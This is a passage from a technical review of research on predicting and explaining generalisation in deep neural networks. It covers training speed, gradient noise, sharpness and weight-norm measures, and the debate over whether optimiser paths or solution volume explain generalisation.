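| Shallow, no dropout | 7,000 | 20 |
| Shallow, with dropout | 8,000 | 18 |
| Deep, no dropout | 3,000 | 14 |
| Deep, with dropout | 4,000 | 12 |

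There are six pairs. In the four that differ in depth, the shallower network is slower and has the larger gap, so these count as agreements. The other two differ only in dropout, and in both the slower network has the smaller gap. The coefficient is therefore $(4-2)/6 = 0.33$, a moderate positive correlation between slow training and a large gap that comes entirely from the pairs that differ in depth. Someone deciding whether to use dropout at a fixed depth would choose the network with the larger gap every time if they picked the faster one.

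Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed the coefficient for one hyperparameter at a time, within groups of networks that differed only in that hyperparameter. Their main score, $\Psi$, is the average over the hyperparameters. In the example, the coefficient is 1 for depth and −1 for dropout, so $\Psi$ is 0. They give a similar case from their own networks, in which a measure that depended on each network's depth and was otherwise random would score 0.362 on the ordinary coefficient but only 0.11 on $\Psi$.

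### What happened to the networks that fitted soonest

Four of the measures came from the training process. Two were the number of steps from the start of training until cross-entropy reached 0.1, and the number from there to 0.01. The other two were gradient noise, the variance of the gradient across training examples, after the first epoch and at the end of training. In the CIFAR-10 results below, a positive number means that a higher value of the measure went with a larger generalisation gap.

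| What varied | Steps to 0.1 | Steps from 0.1 to 0.01 | Gradient noise, first epoch | Gradient noise, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.664 | −0.151 | 0.071 | 0.452 |
| Dropout | −0.861 | −0.069 | 0.378 | 0.119 |
| Learning rate | −0.255 | −0.014 | 0.376 | 0.427 |
| Depth | 0.440 | 0.114 | −0.517 | 0.141 |
| Optimiser | −0.030 | 0.072 | 0.121 | 0.245 |
| Weight decay | −0.628 | −0.046 | 0.221 | 0.432 |
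| Width | 0.043 | −0.021 | 0.037 | 0.230 |
| Average ($\Psi$) | −0.279 | −0.016 | 0.098 | 0.292 |
| All pairs ($\tau$) | −0.264 | −0.088 | 0.070 | 0.311 |

The average of −0.279 for steps to 0.1 means that the slower network had the smaller gap in roughly 64 per cent of comparisons. The average was similar for the five repetitions (−0.285) and the SVHN networks (−0.252), so the result did not depend on one set of runs. The number of steps from 0.1 to 0.01 had almost no relation to the gap.

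Much of the effect comes from regularisation, because dropout and weight decay slow training by making the data harder to fit and also reduce overfitting. Deeper networks also generalised better, but they tended to reach 0.1 sooner, especially on SVHN, where the coefficient was 0.956. This may be why Lyle and colleagues found that fast training went with low test loss, since their networks differed in depth and width but not in regularisation. Width made little difference here, though, so only the depth results agree with theirs.

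The result for batch size depends on whether one counts steps or epochs. A network with batches of 32 takes four times as many steps per epoch as one with batches of 128, so it can need more steps but fewer passes through the data. In the repeated runs, Jiang and colleagues also recorded the training loss after one epoch. When only batch size varied, networks with a lower loss after one epoch tended to have a smaller gap (coefficient 0.394), but so did networks that took more steps to reach 0.1 (−0.680). Small batches therefore look fast in epochs but slow in steps. The main finding does not depend on this choice, because the average for steps to 0.1 in the original runs is still −0.215 when batch size is left out. The loss after one epoch averaged only 0.035 over all seven hyperparameters, which makes it nearly useless for ranking these networks.

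As a benchmark for such scores, Jiang and colleagues added random errors to the networks' true gaps and ranked the networks by the results. Errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gave a $\Psi$ of 0.256. Steps to 0.1 would score slightly higher if one knew in advance to prefer the slower network.

Hardt and colleagues had suggested keeping the model that reaches a low training error soonest. That would usually have been a mistake with these networks. The results don't contradict their theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the generalisation gap, but they show that the bound can't be relied on to rank networks.

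Jiang and colleagues judged that speed and gradient noise "can be predictive of generalization", and noted that a correlation of either sign could be informative. The evidence is stronger for gradient noise at the end of training, because its coefficient was positive for all seven hyperparameters. But its average coefficient fell from 0.292 to 0.221 over the repeated runs and to 0.131 on SVHN, where the coefficient for dropout was negative.

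Gradient noise is also less closely related to gradient agreement than it may seem. If $\alpha$ is the agreement ratio of Chatterjee and Zielinski, the variance of the gradients is

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{the mean squared length of the gradients}.$$

On ImageNet, $\alpha$ was tiny even when agreement peaked, so the first factor is almost exactly 1 and gradient noise mostly reflects the lengths of the individual gradients. The results neither confirm nor refute the idea that agreement between examples helps networks generalise.

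### Is speed a cause or a side effect?

Varying one hyperparameter at a time does not establish whether a measure is itself connected to generalisation. More dropout, for example, could slow training and separately reduce the gap, without the slower training causing the reduction. Jiang and colleagues addressed this with conditional mutual information. For a pair of networks, it quantifies how much knowing which has the higher value on the measure helps to predict which has the larger gap. It ranges from 0 to 1 and ignores the direction of the relation. They calculated it with the values of zero, one or two hyperparameters already known, and kept the lowest result.

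For steps to 0.1, the score was 0.050 with no other information and 0.013 in the least favourable case. The corresponding scores for gradient noise at the end of training were 0.071 and 0.033. A random measure scored below 0.001 throughout. Speed therefore carried a little information that no two hyperparameters could account for, but there were seven hyperparameters, and the test did not cover larger combinations. Comparing runs that differ only in their random starting weights and data order would be a more direct test, although their generalisation gaps may be too similar to rank.

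Some final-network measures did much better. The best was a measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, based on how much one can change the weights, in proportion to their sizes, before training error rises to 10 per cent. Its $\Psi$ was 0.516, and its mutual information was 0.174 with no other information and 0.054 in the least favourable case. Others failed badly. A measure from a well-known bound, the product of the layers' largest singular values, had a $\Psi$ of −0.434. The distance between the starting and final weights had a $\Psi$ of −0.341, so networks whose weights had moved further tended to generalise better. One would expect the opposite from the kernel theory of Arora and colleagues, in which a short distance gives a low bound, but these networks are much narrower than that theory requires.

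### Are random labels an artificial test?

Randomising different shares of the labels is an easy way to produce networks with very different generalisation gaps. Jiang and colleagues rejected this method because it changes the dataset artificially, and conclusions drawn from such networks may not hold for ordinary ones.

The results on time to fit support their objection. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, slow training was associated with poor generalisation because random labels caused both, but among Jiang and colleagues' networks, all trained on true labels, it was associated with good generalisation. A collection that mixed networks trained on random and true labels could show a correlation of either sign, depending on how many of each it contained. Loftus's tail index had a similar problem. It tracked test accuracy almost perfectly when the share of wrong labels varied, but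 poorly when only the training settings varied.

Changing a hyperparameter can affect a signal directly, whatever the network is learning. Batch size, for example, changes the number of steps in an epoch. Randomising the labels avoids this problem because the network, images and settings stay the same, so any systematic change in a signal must come from the labels. This makes random-label experiments useful for rejecting a proposed explanation of generalisation, but they are poor evidence that a signal can rank the networks an engineer would actually choose between.

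### Failures that averages hide

$\Psi$ is still an average, so it can hide situations where a measure fails. A measure that is always right in nine situations and always wrong in a tenth has an average error rate of only 10 per cent, but in the tenth its predictions would be more accurate reversed. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) looked at the worst case because, they argued, a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part.

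They defined an environment as two training set-ups that differ in one respect, such as three layers against four. They trained ten networks with each set-up, which gave 100 pairs per environment, and calculated the sign-error of each measure. This is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[1-\operatorname{sign}(g'-g)\,\operatorname{sign}(\mu'-\mu)\big],$$

or the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order. A coin toss would score 0.5. They gave more weight to pairs with clearly different gaps, and discarded environments where the differences were mostly within the noise of measurement. The study covered 24 measures, taken from those of Jiang and colleagues, and made 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

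Each of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was wrong about all the pairs. Most of them correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. The effect of depth was much harder to predict, and many measures failed in most of the environments where depth changed. One of the better measures, based on flatness, worked well for a change from three layers to four but failed completely for a change from four to five. The effect of width was hard to test because width hardly affected generalisation in networks that were already large. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width had big enough differences in the generalisation gap.

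That last figure also affects how to interpret the earlier results. Jiang and colleagues did not filter out noise, so some of their near-zero coefficients, including those for width, may be due to generalisation gaps that hardly differed between networks rather than to a poor measure.

Requiring a measure to work in every one of thousands of environments is a strict test, and Dziugaite and colleagues did not expect any theory to pass it. They used the failures to find where each measure could be trusted. On SVHN alone, some measures were fairly reliable in 90 per cent of environments. An engineer who only varies the learning rate can use a measure that works for learning rates, however it behaves when depth changes. A single reliable failure is more serious for an explanation of why networks generalise, because it means the explanation has left something out.

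Dziugaite and colleagues discuss only failures of measures taken on the final network, but time to fit would also fail their test. In the table above, slower training went with a smaller gap when dropout varied and a larger one when depth varied, so neither "prefer the fast network" nor "prefer the slow one" would be right in both cases.

### A competition to predict the gap

Comparisons on this scale need thousands of trained networks, which few researchers can afford to produce. In *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) therefore invited people to submit code for a measure, and the organisers ran it on networks they had already trained. The code received a network and its training data, and had to return a higher number for networks with larger generalisation gaps.

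The competition had eight tasks, each a collection of convolutional networks of one type trained on one of six image datasets. Entrants could download two tasks to develop their measures and saw their scores on two more during the competition. The last four, with photographs of flowers, pets, clothing and the objects in CIFAR-10, decided the winners. The score was again conditional mutual information. All the networks had fitted their training data closely, so ranking them by generalisation gap was nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy, as *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out.

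In practice, entrants could use only measures of the final network, because the organisers supplied no loss curves or gradients from training, removed the dropout layers and did not disclose the optimiser. The competition therefore did not test whether a record of training would have helped predict generalisation.

*Gi and Pal Scores* (2021) describes Natekar and Sharma's winning entry, which combined two quantities. The first was the network's accuracy on equal-weight averages of training inputs. The second was the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class's examples inside the network with the distance between classes. The index is low when classes are compact and well separated. *Gi and Pal Scores* extended the first idea by measuring how accuracy changes as inputs become more distorted, and its scores were competitive with the winning entry.

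*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) used an image generator to make a synthetic test set and measured each network's accuracy on it. This method beat all three top teams by a large margin on tasks that involved CIFAR-10 or networks similar to VGG, an older convolutional design.

The mixtures and the generated pictures both substitute for held-out data, so they are useful when labelled examples are scarce but do little to explain generalisation. *Input margins can predict generalization too* makes this criticism of the synthetic test set, which does not connect a network's ability to generalise with any of the network's characteristics. The organisers had hoped for measures that would lead to a better theory, but a competition judged only on predictive score gives entrants no reason to prefer such measures.

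### Bounds that rise while test error falls

Many final-network measures come from generalisation bounds of the general form $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ measures the complexity of the trained network and $n$ is the number of examples. $C$ depends on the final weights, which change with the data, so adding examples raises the bound if $C$ grows faster than $n$.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter trained small networks on increasingly large sets of handwritten digits, until each network classified nearly all of its training digits by a wide margin. As the training sets grew, test error fell steadily, but several leading generalization bounds increased. Dziugaite and colleagues saw the same fault in some bounds based on weight norms, mostly for shallow, narrow networks.

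Nagarajan and Kolter also showed that the problem can lie in the type of bound. Uniform convergence bounds limit the difference between training and test error for all the networks in a set at once, whatever sample is drawn. In one experiment, the two classes were points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other, and the trained network classified new points well. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The result looked like an ordinary sample, but the network got every point wrong. A uniform bound has to cover such samples too, so it has to allow for a very large difference between the network's error on the sample and its low test error.

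Gastpar and colleagues (2023) found a more general limit. According to Zhang and Louis's (2025) summary in *Position*, no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with many more weights than they need to fit their data. Intuitively, the same network and training data are compatible with some sources of new examples on which the network does well and others on which it does badly. A bound that must hold for all these sources will be far too high for those on which the network does well.

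These results limit what a bound can guarantee, but a measure could still rank networks correctly when its value is far too high. This is why Jiang and colleagues tested rankings.

### Large changes in a measure with little change in test error

Rankings have a different weakness, which Zhang and Louis examined by making small changes to training that hardly affected test error. One of their main examples is the path norm, which multiplies together the squared weights along each route from the network's input to its output, then adds up the products. It was among the better measures in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, with a $\Psi$ of 0.311.

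Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST. With ordinary gradient descent plus momentum (which carries over part of each previous step) and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as the dataset grew. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and the same learning rate, the path norm was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. When they reduced Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started above 100,000 for small datasets and fell by four orders of magnitude as the dataset grew. Test errors were similar in all three cases. When Zhang and Louis instead randomised a growing share of the labels, the same change in Adam's learning rate reversed the path norm's trend.

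The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted their data. With momentum, it drifted slowly down after training accuracy reached 100 per cent. With Adam at the higher learning rate, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and was still rising after the networks had fitted the data. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy never reaches zero, so gradient descent can keep reducing it by scaling up the network's outputs, even if the predicted labels stay the same. The final path norm then depends partly on when the experimenter stopped training.

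In these runs, the network trained with momentum reached 100 per cent training accuracy after about 27 epochs, and the one trained with Adam at the same learning rate took about 114, yet they generalised similarly. Adam took more than four times as long, while random labels slowed the networks of Zhang and colleagues by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. The comparison is rough because the networks and datasets were different, but it suggests that changing the optimiser can affect time to fit as much as replacing every label does. It also agrees with the coefficient of −0.030 that Jiang and colleagues found when only the optimiser varied.

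One measure, based on flatness and the size of the weights, changed little between optimisers. But it gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on digits. Zhang and Louis preferred a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. That probability is a form of the marginal likelihood that Lyle and colleagues linked to training speed. The bound put the three datasets in the right order and rose smoothly as more labels became random. However, it does not depend on how a network was trained, so it cannot rank networks that differ only in optimiser, learning rate or batch size.

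The clearest argument against measures based on the size of the weights is mathematical. In some networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves every output unchanged. Zhang and Louis proved that training such a network with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same predictions at every step as a matched run in which the learning rate grows exponentially. The weights in the second run can become enormous, so measures based on their size can grow by orders of magnitude even though the two networks make identical predictions. Time to fit does not have this defect, because both runs fit their data at the same step. Raw gradient noise may have it, because larger weights mean smaller gradients in such a network.

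### Choosing a network for altered images

All these comparisons used test data from the same source as the training data. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the comparison with test data from a different distribution. They trained three types of convolutional network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted or slightly perturbed versions with the same classes.

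Measures that predicted the gap on clean images did not reliably predict it on altered ones. Sharpness measures were the most consistent. Some others, including measures of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, were barely related to the gap on clean images but positively related to it on altered images. The strength of these relations depended on the architecture.

Nakai and colleagues then used each measure to choose one network from a pool, and compared that network's gap on altered images with the best and worst gaps in the pool. A score of 0 means the chosen network was the best in the pool, and 1 means it was the worst. These are the averages over 26 pools.

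| Method of choosing | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by distance from the starting weights | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | 0.135 | 0.088 to 0.189 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Accuracy on clean held-out images | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122 to 0.275 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
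| Loss on clean held-out images | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |

If the gaps in a pool of networks ranged from 20 to 40 points, selecting a network by the best measure would give an average gap of about 22.6 points, compared with 23.6 for selecting by clean held-out accuracy and 27.9 for selecting at random. The intervals for the first two overlap heavily, so the advantage over an ordinary held-out set is uncertain. Nakai and colleagues also restricted the main analysis to networks with very low training loss, using a threshold they had not fixed in advance.

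The averages again hid failures in particular settings. For one architecture, many measures were reliable when only weight decay varied, but were close to chance or worse when only the learning rate did. Using the generalisation gap as the target is another limitation, because the network with the smallest gap is not always the most accurate, as in the protein tasks of Nagarsekar and colleagues.

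The "optimization-based" measures that Nakai and colleagues included are statistics of gradients, and none records how long a network took to fit its data. Their benchmark therefore does not show whether networks that reach a low loss slowly, which generalised better on clean images in 2019, also cope better with altered ones.

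## From 2019: how much the optimiser's path matters

Training-time signals come from the path the weights take during training. Suppose someone instead drew sets of weights at random and kept the first set that fitted the training data. If that network generalised as well as a trained one, the path could not be what makes networks generalise, and we could learn less from a record of it.

Many researchers think the path matters. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, explains their view that gradient-based training has an implicit bias, meaning that it tends to find solutions that generalise even when nothing in the loss favours them. The rival view, the volume hypothesis, is that solutions that generalise take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, so almost any method of fitting the data will find one.

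### Equal training loss, unequal test error

Ordinary training can reach solutions that fit the data but generalise badly. Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in two stages. For the first 30 epochs they swapped some labels at random, and for the next 80 they used the correct ones. From each run they took the saved network whose training loss was closest to 0.006. These networks all classified every training image correctly, but the more labels had been wrong in the first stage, the worse the network did on test images. Starting from larger random weights also made test performance worse.

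Training loss is a poor guide to generalisation partly because larger weights can lower the cross-entropy without changing any predictions. Liao and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer to the same size and computed the losses again. For a group of three-layer networks, the rescaled training loss predicted test loss almost perfectly, but it predicted test error less reliably. A network trained on random labels classified all the training images correctly and the test images no better than chance, yet its rescaled losses on the two sets were similar, and both were close to the loss from guessing.

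Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas produced a much larger difference in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019). They made several copies of every training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy, and gave each copy a random label. After a network had memorised these copies, they trained it on the original images with their true labels. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Training accuracy was at least 99.99 per cent in every case shown.

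| Training on true labels | From random weights | After memorising random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| With weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| With data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| With momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| With all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Any bias plain gradient descent has towards good solutions was too weak to undo the bad start, but each of the three additions undid most of the damage. Liu and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps training leave a bad region, as well as affecting which of several equally well-fitting solutions it reaches. Training doesn't normally start from memorised random labels, though, so the experiment does not show how much regularisation matters from an ordinary start.

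### Could an observer have told?

Liu and colleagues found that training accuracy reached 100 per cent equally fast from both starting points, so time to fit would not have identified the networks that generalised poorly.

The distance the weights moved would have been more useful. With plain gradient descent, a ResNet-18 that started from random weights moved 0.95 times the length of its final weight vector, while one that had first memorised random labels moved only 0.21 times. A short distance was therefore a bad sign for these networks, although it gives a low bound on test loss in the kernel theory of Arora and colleagues, which assumes a random start. Distance did not separate true labels from random ones when both runs started from random weights, since fitting the random labels moved the weights 0.87 times their final length.

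Training from ordinary starting weights can also reach a solution that generalises poorly if the loss is lower for such solutions. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) describes a "poisoned" loss with an added term that is small when the network misclassifies an extra set of images from the same source. A ResNet-18 trained normally on SVHN had 97.1 per cent test accuracy. Trained from the same starting weights with the poisoned loss, it had 28.2 per cent. Both networks had 100 per cent training accuracy.

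The comparison covers only finished networks, so it doesn't show whether the poisoned run was slower to fit its training set. It probably was, because the extra images act like examples with wrong labels, and their gradients should conflict with those of similar, correctly labelled images. An observer who could see the whole loss would not need slower fitting as a clue.

### The argument from volume

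In the poisoning experiments, the researchers also switched to the poisoned loss at many points along an ordinary training run on a toy dataset. They found a bad solution near every point, although ordinary training had not settled on any of these solutions.

The paper's explanation is that the basin around a bad solution, meaning the region where the loss stays low, is much smaller. On SVHN, the basins around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around bad ones. Differences this large are possible because small differences in width multiply across dimensions. The small ResNet-18 that the researchers trained on CIFAR-10 has about 270,000 weights. In a space with that many dimensions, making a basin 9 per cent wider in every direction increases its volume by more than 10,000 orders of magnitude. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to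 define volume so that merely rescaling the weights does not change it.

A simple calculation makes the argument without measuring any basins. Let $p$ be the probability that random weights compute the correct rule. A network with an error rate above $\epsilon$ gets $n$ random training examples right with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. If one keeps drawing weights until a set fits the data, the chance of ending up with an error rate above $\epsilon$ is therefore at most

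$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)^n}{p} \le \frac{e^{-\epsilon n}}{p}.$$

Even if only one set of weights in $10^{100}$ computes the rule, 10,000 training examples are enough to make an error rate above 2.4 per cent very unlikely. Random labels follow no rule, and with two classes, random weights match a random labelling with an average probability of $2^{-n}$. Substituting this for $p$ gives a bound that allows any error rate up to 69 per cent.

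The argument needs $p$ to be not too small, which is plausible for simple rules. If a small network can compute the rule, a large one can compute it in an enormous number of ways, because many of its weights can vary without affecting the result. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range. If a network of width $w$ and depth $d$ closely approximates the rule, a random network of width $W$ and depth $D$ that fits the data has an error rate of at most about

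$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants. With $w=10$, $d=3$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The bound can therefore be informative with fewer examples than weights, but it would still need a great many examples.

Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, which the random network has to fit as well. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at around $W\epsilon$ as the amount of data grows. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. It therefore does not explain why networks can fit many wrong labels and still generalise.

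Training speed is still relevant under the volume argument. The share of weight space that fits the data is the marginal likelihood, and Lyle and colleagues showed that this measures training speed in Bayesian models, so learning quickly and having a large volume of solutions are equivalent there. Speed would then indicate how well the architecture suits the data, and we would not need to assume that gradient descent has a special bias towards good solutions.

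### Comparing trained networks with random ones

Drawing random weights until they fit thousands of images would take far too long, so Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated what this would produce using a Gaussian process, which describes random networks of infinite width. They compared the estimate with networks trained on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. These networks had two hidden layers of 1,024 units (about 1.9 million weights). Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels to all 100 test images, which leaves about $10^{30}$ possible functions that fit the training data.

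They trained a million networks and took a million samples from the Gaussian process. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90 per cent of the results with both methods. The two methods' probabilities for these functions usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Mean test error was 1.88 per cent for the trained networks and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process samples.

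Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, and with convolutional networks on images of clothing and a recurrent network on film reviews. They concluded that the bias towards functions that generalise comes mainly from the architecture and is present before training starts. The tasks all had two classes and at most 100 test examples, and the study approximated the random networks as infinitely wide. Even so, the agreement is hard to explain if most of the bias comes from gradient descent.

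In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) used a "guess and check" method to find networks that fit their training data. They set every weight of a LeNet, a small convolutional network with just over 10,000 weights, to a random value between −1 and 1. They repeated this until the network classified all its training images correctly. The tasks used two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training images. Some settings of the weights fit the training images but get all 10,000 test images wrong, yet the networks found by guessing had test accuracy similar to that of networks trained by gradient descent.

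Networks found by guessing and by gradient descent perform similarly only when they have about the same training loss, which Chiang and colleagues calculated after rescaling each layer. When losses were not matched, gradient descent did much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses. Part of gradient descent's advantage in these experiments therefore comes from reaching solutions with lower loss, which the volume hypothesis does not explain.

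Guessing is impractical for much larger training sets. If each guess labelled images by coin toss, fitting 32 of them would take about 4 billion attempts and fitting 64 would take about $10^{19}$. Real networks need fewer attempts because of their bias, but the number still rises steeply. For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues used searches that change the weights without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time. These also generalised about as well as gradient descent, but the researchers did not count them as direct support for the volume hypothesis because each search follows its own path.

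Theoretical results for larger networks are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) analyses matrix factorisation, a simplified model that learns a matrix as a product of other matrices. Solutions found by guess and check generalised better as the model became deeper. They generalised worse as it became wider, and were provably worse than those found by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues had seen performance improve with width in their small networks, so neither finding about width necessarily holds for networks in general. The 2025 paper calls the hypothesis an open question for wide and deep networks.

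### Why networks generalise at all, and why some do better

Mingard and colleagues distinguish a first-order effect, the strong bias that makes networks generalise at all, from second-order effects, which depend on settings such as the optimiser and batch size. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* gives an idea of their relative sizes. A linear model with about as many weights as a small ResNet-18 fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but scored 49 per cent on test images, while the ResNet scored 92 per cent. Thirteen optimisers, two of which did not follow the gradient, all trained another convolutional network to generalise far better than the linear model, although their results differed.

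Second-order effects can still determine whether a network is useful. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images in every step, which removes the randomness of small batches. They changed the settings until the network matched one trained in the usual way.

| Method | Epochs | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images (%) |
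|---|---|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 300 | 117,000 | 95.70 |
| All images, same settings | 300 | 300 | 75.42 |
| Longer training, new learning rates | 3,000 | 3,000 | 87.36 |
| Also limiting the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 3,000 | 93.85 |
| Also penalising large gradients | 3,000 | 3,000 | 95.68 |

The penalty in the last row imitates a known side effect of small batches. Training with them tends to favour weights at which the gradient is small on each batch separately, and not just on average. Geiping and colleagues divided the images into fixed blocks and added to the loss

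$$\frac{\eta}{4|\mathcal B|}\sum_{B\in\mathcal B}\lVert\nabla L_B(w)\rVert^2,$$

where $L_B$ is the loss on block $B$ and $|\mathcal B|$ is the number of blocks. Before they added it, the full-batch network had reached about the same training loss as the ordinary one, but its test error was around 6 per cent instead of 4. Adding the penalty to ordinary small-batch training made no significant difference, presumably because small batches already had the same effect.

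These networks were still trained on randomly cropped and flipped images. When Geiping and colleagues removed all randomness from training and used ten fixed versions of each image, accuracy was 95.11 per cent. Networks therefore don't need random batches to generalise well. But the researchers still used gradient descent, and had to change its path in several ways to recover 20 points of accuracy. Their results also make time to fit harder to use as a predictor of generalisation, because the full-batch run generalised as well as the ordinary run but took ten times as many epochs and a thirty-ninth as many steps.

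### Does the initial bias survive training?

If the bias that matters is present before training, the starting weights might affect the finished network. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this by multiplying the random starting weights of a ResNet-9 by different amounts. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, every network reached more than 99.5 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy was 85.0 per cent with the smallest starting weights and 58.6 per cent with the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs barely changed the difference.

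Networks with larger starting weights took much longer to fit their data and generalised worse, so training time was a useful warning sign. This is the opposite of the average result in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, where slower training went with better generalisation. With Adam, the time to fit hardly depended on the scale of the starting weights, and average test accuracy varied by only 4.3 points.

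A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $abx$ shows how a network can retain information about its start. With squared error and very small steps, the two weights change at the rates

$$\dot a = -2(abx-y)\,bx, \qquad \dot b = -2(abx-y)\,ax.$$

Multiplying the first by $2a$ and the second by $2b$ gives the same result, so $a^2$ and $b^2$ change by the same amount and $a^2-b^2$ stays constant. If the correct product is 1, a start with $a=b$ and both positive ends at $a=b=1$, while a start at $a=3$, $b=0$ ends near $a=3.02$, $b=0.33$. Both solutions fit perfectly and compute the same function, so the example explains how the memory of the starting point persists but not why it harms generalisation.

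Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ removes the memory by multiplying $a^2-b^2$ by $e^{-2T}$, where $T$ is $\lambda$ times the sum of the step sizes. About 15 per cent of the difference remains at $T=0.94$, and less than 0.01 per cent at $T=4.7$. In the real networks, test accuracy varied by 17.4 points across starting scales when $T$ was 0.94, but by less than 1 point when $T$ was 4.7. With a standard combination of a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation, the variation vanished and accuracy rose to 94.2 per cent.

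Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the initial bias. This is too strong as an answer to the first-order question. Even their worst group of networks scored 58.6 per cent, when guessing would give 10, so something common to all the runs produced a good deal of generalisation. The conclusion is better supported for the second-order question. The networks used batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of the weights in the layers before it, so larger starting weights probably changed the initial functions little and mainly made each step smaller relative to the weights. If so, the 26-point difference came mostly from the optimiser's path.

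If volume explains why networks generalise at all, that explanation applies to every optimiser and cannot rank networks that differ only in how they were trained. The function-space bound that Zhang and Louis preferred has the same limitation. A signal from the training path could help to rank such networks. But time to fit is not a reliable way to detect a bad path, because it was no different for the bad networks of Liu and colleagues and clearly longer for those of Das and colleagues.

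### The flattest solutions can memorise

Flatness links the two views, because flat solutions have wide basins and several versions of gradient descent tend to find them. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, showed that even the flattest possible solution can fail completely on new data. Their inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the average curvature of the loss over all directions. With squared error, the sharpness of a network $f$ that fits its data perfectly is

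$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert\nabla_w f(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

This depends only on how strongly the network's outputs on the training examples respond to the weights, so the formula doesn't directly limit the network's outputs on other examples.

In a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms (adjustable constants added to each unit's input), one of the flattest solutions has a separate neuron for each training example. Each neuron responds only to its own example, so the network outputs zero on every new input. With 100 training examples and $d=30$, it fails on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. Another solution is exactly as flat but uses four neurons that respond to combinations of the input's first two numbers, and it is right on every input. If the first layer has no bias terms, all the flattest solutions generalise, given enough data.

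Wen and colleagues then trained networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, an algorithm that seeks flat solutions. The network with bias terms did not generalise. Another design, with a simplified form of layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's outputs for each input), also has flattest solutions that memorise, but the algorithm found ones that generalise. Something other than flatness must have made the difference. It could be the optimiser's path, or the memorising solutions could be rare, since the proof establishes that they exist but not how common they are.

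The features that a network learns can therefore depend on how it was trained, and networks that differ only in their random seed can learn different rules. The weights distinguish the network with one neuron per example from the network with four, but training loss and flatness do not. In a related design with simplified batch normalisation, Wen and colleagues examined the four largest neurons of a trained network. In each neuron, the weights on the first two inputs were between 12 and 19 in size, and the weights on the other 28 had a combined size of at most 0.03.

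## From 2022: generalisation long after the training data are fitted

Most of the experiments described so far evaluated networks once they had fitted their training data, which can be far too early to tell whether they will generalise. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network that fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do equally well on new ones. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

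### A million steps to learn division

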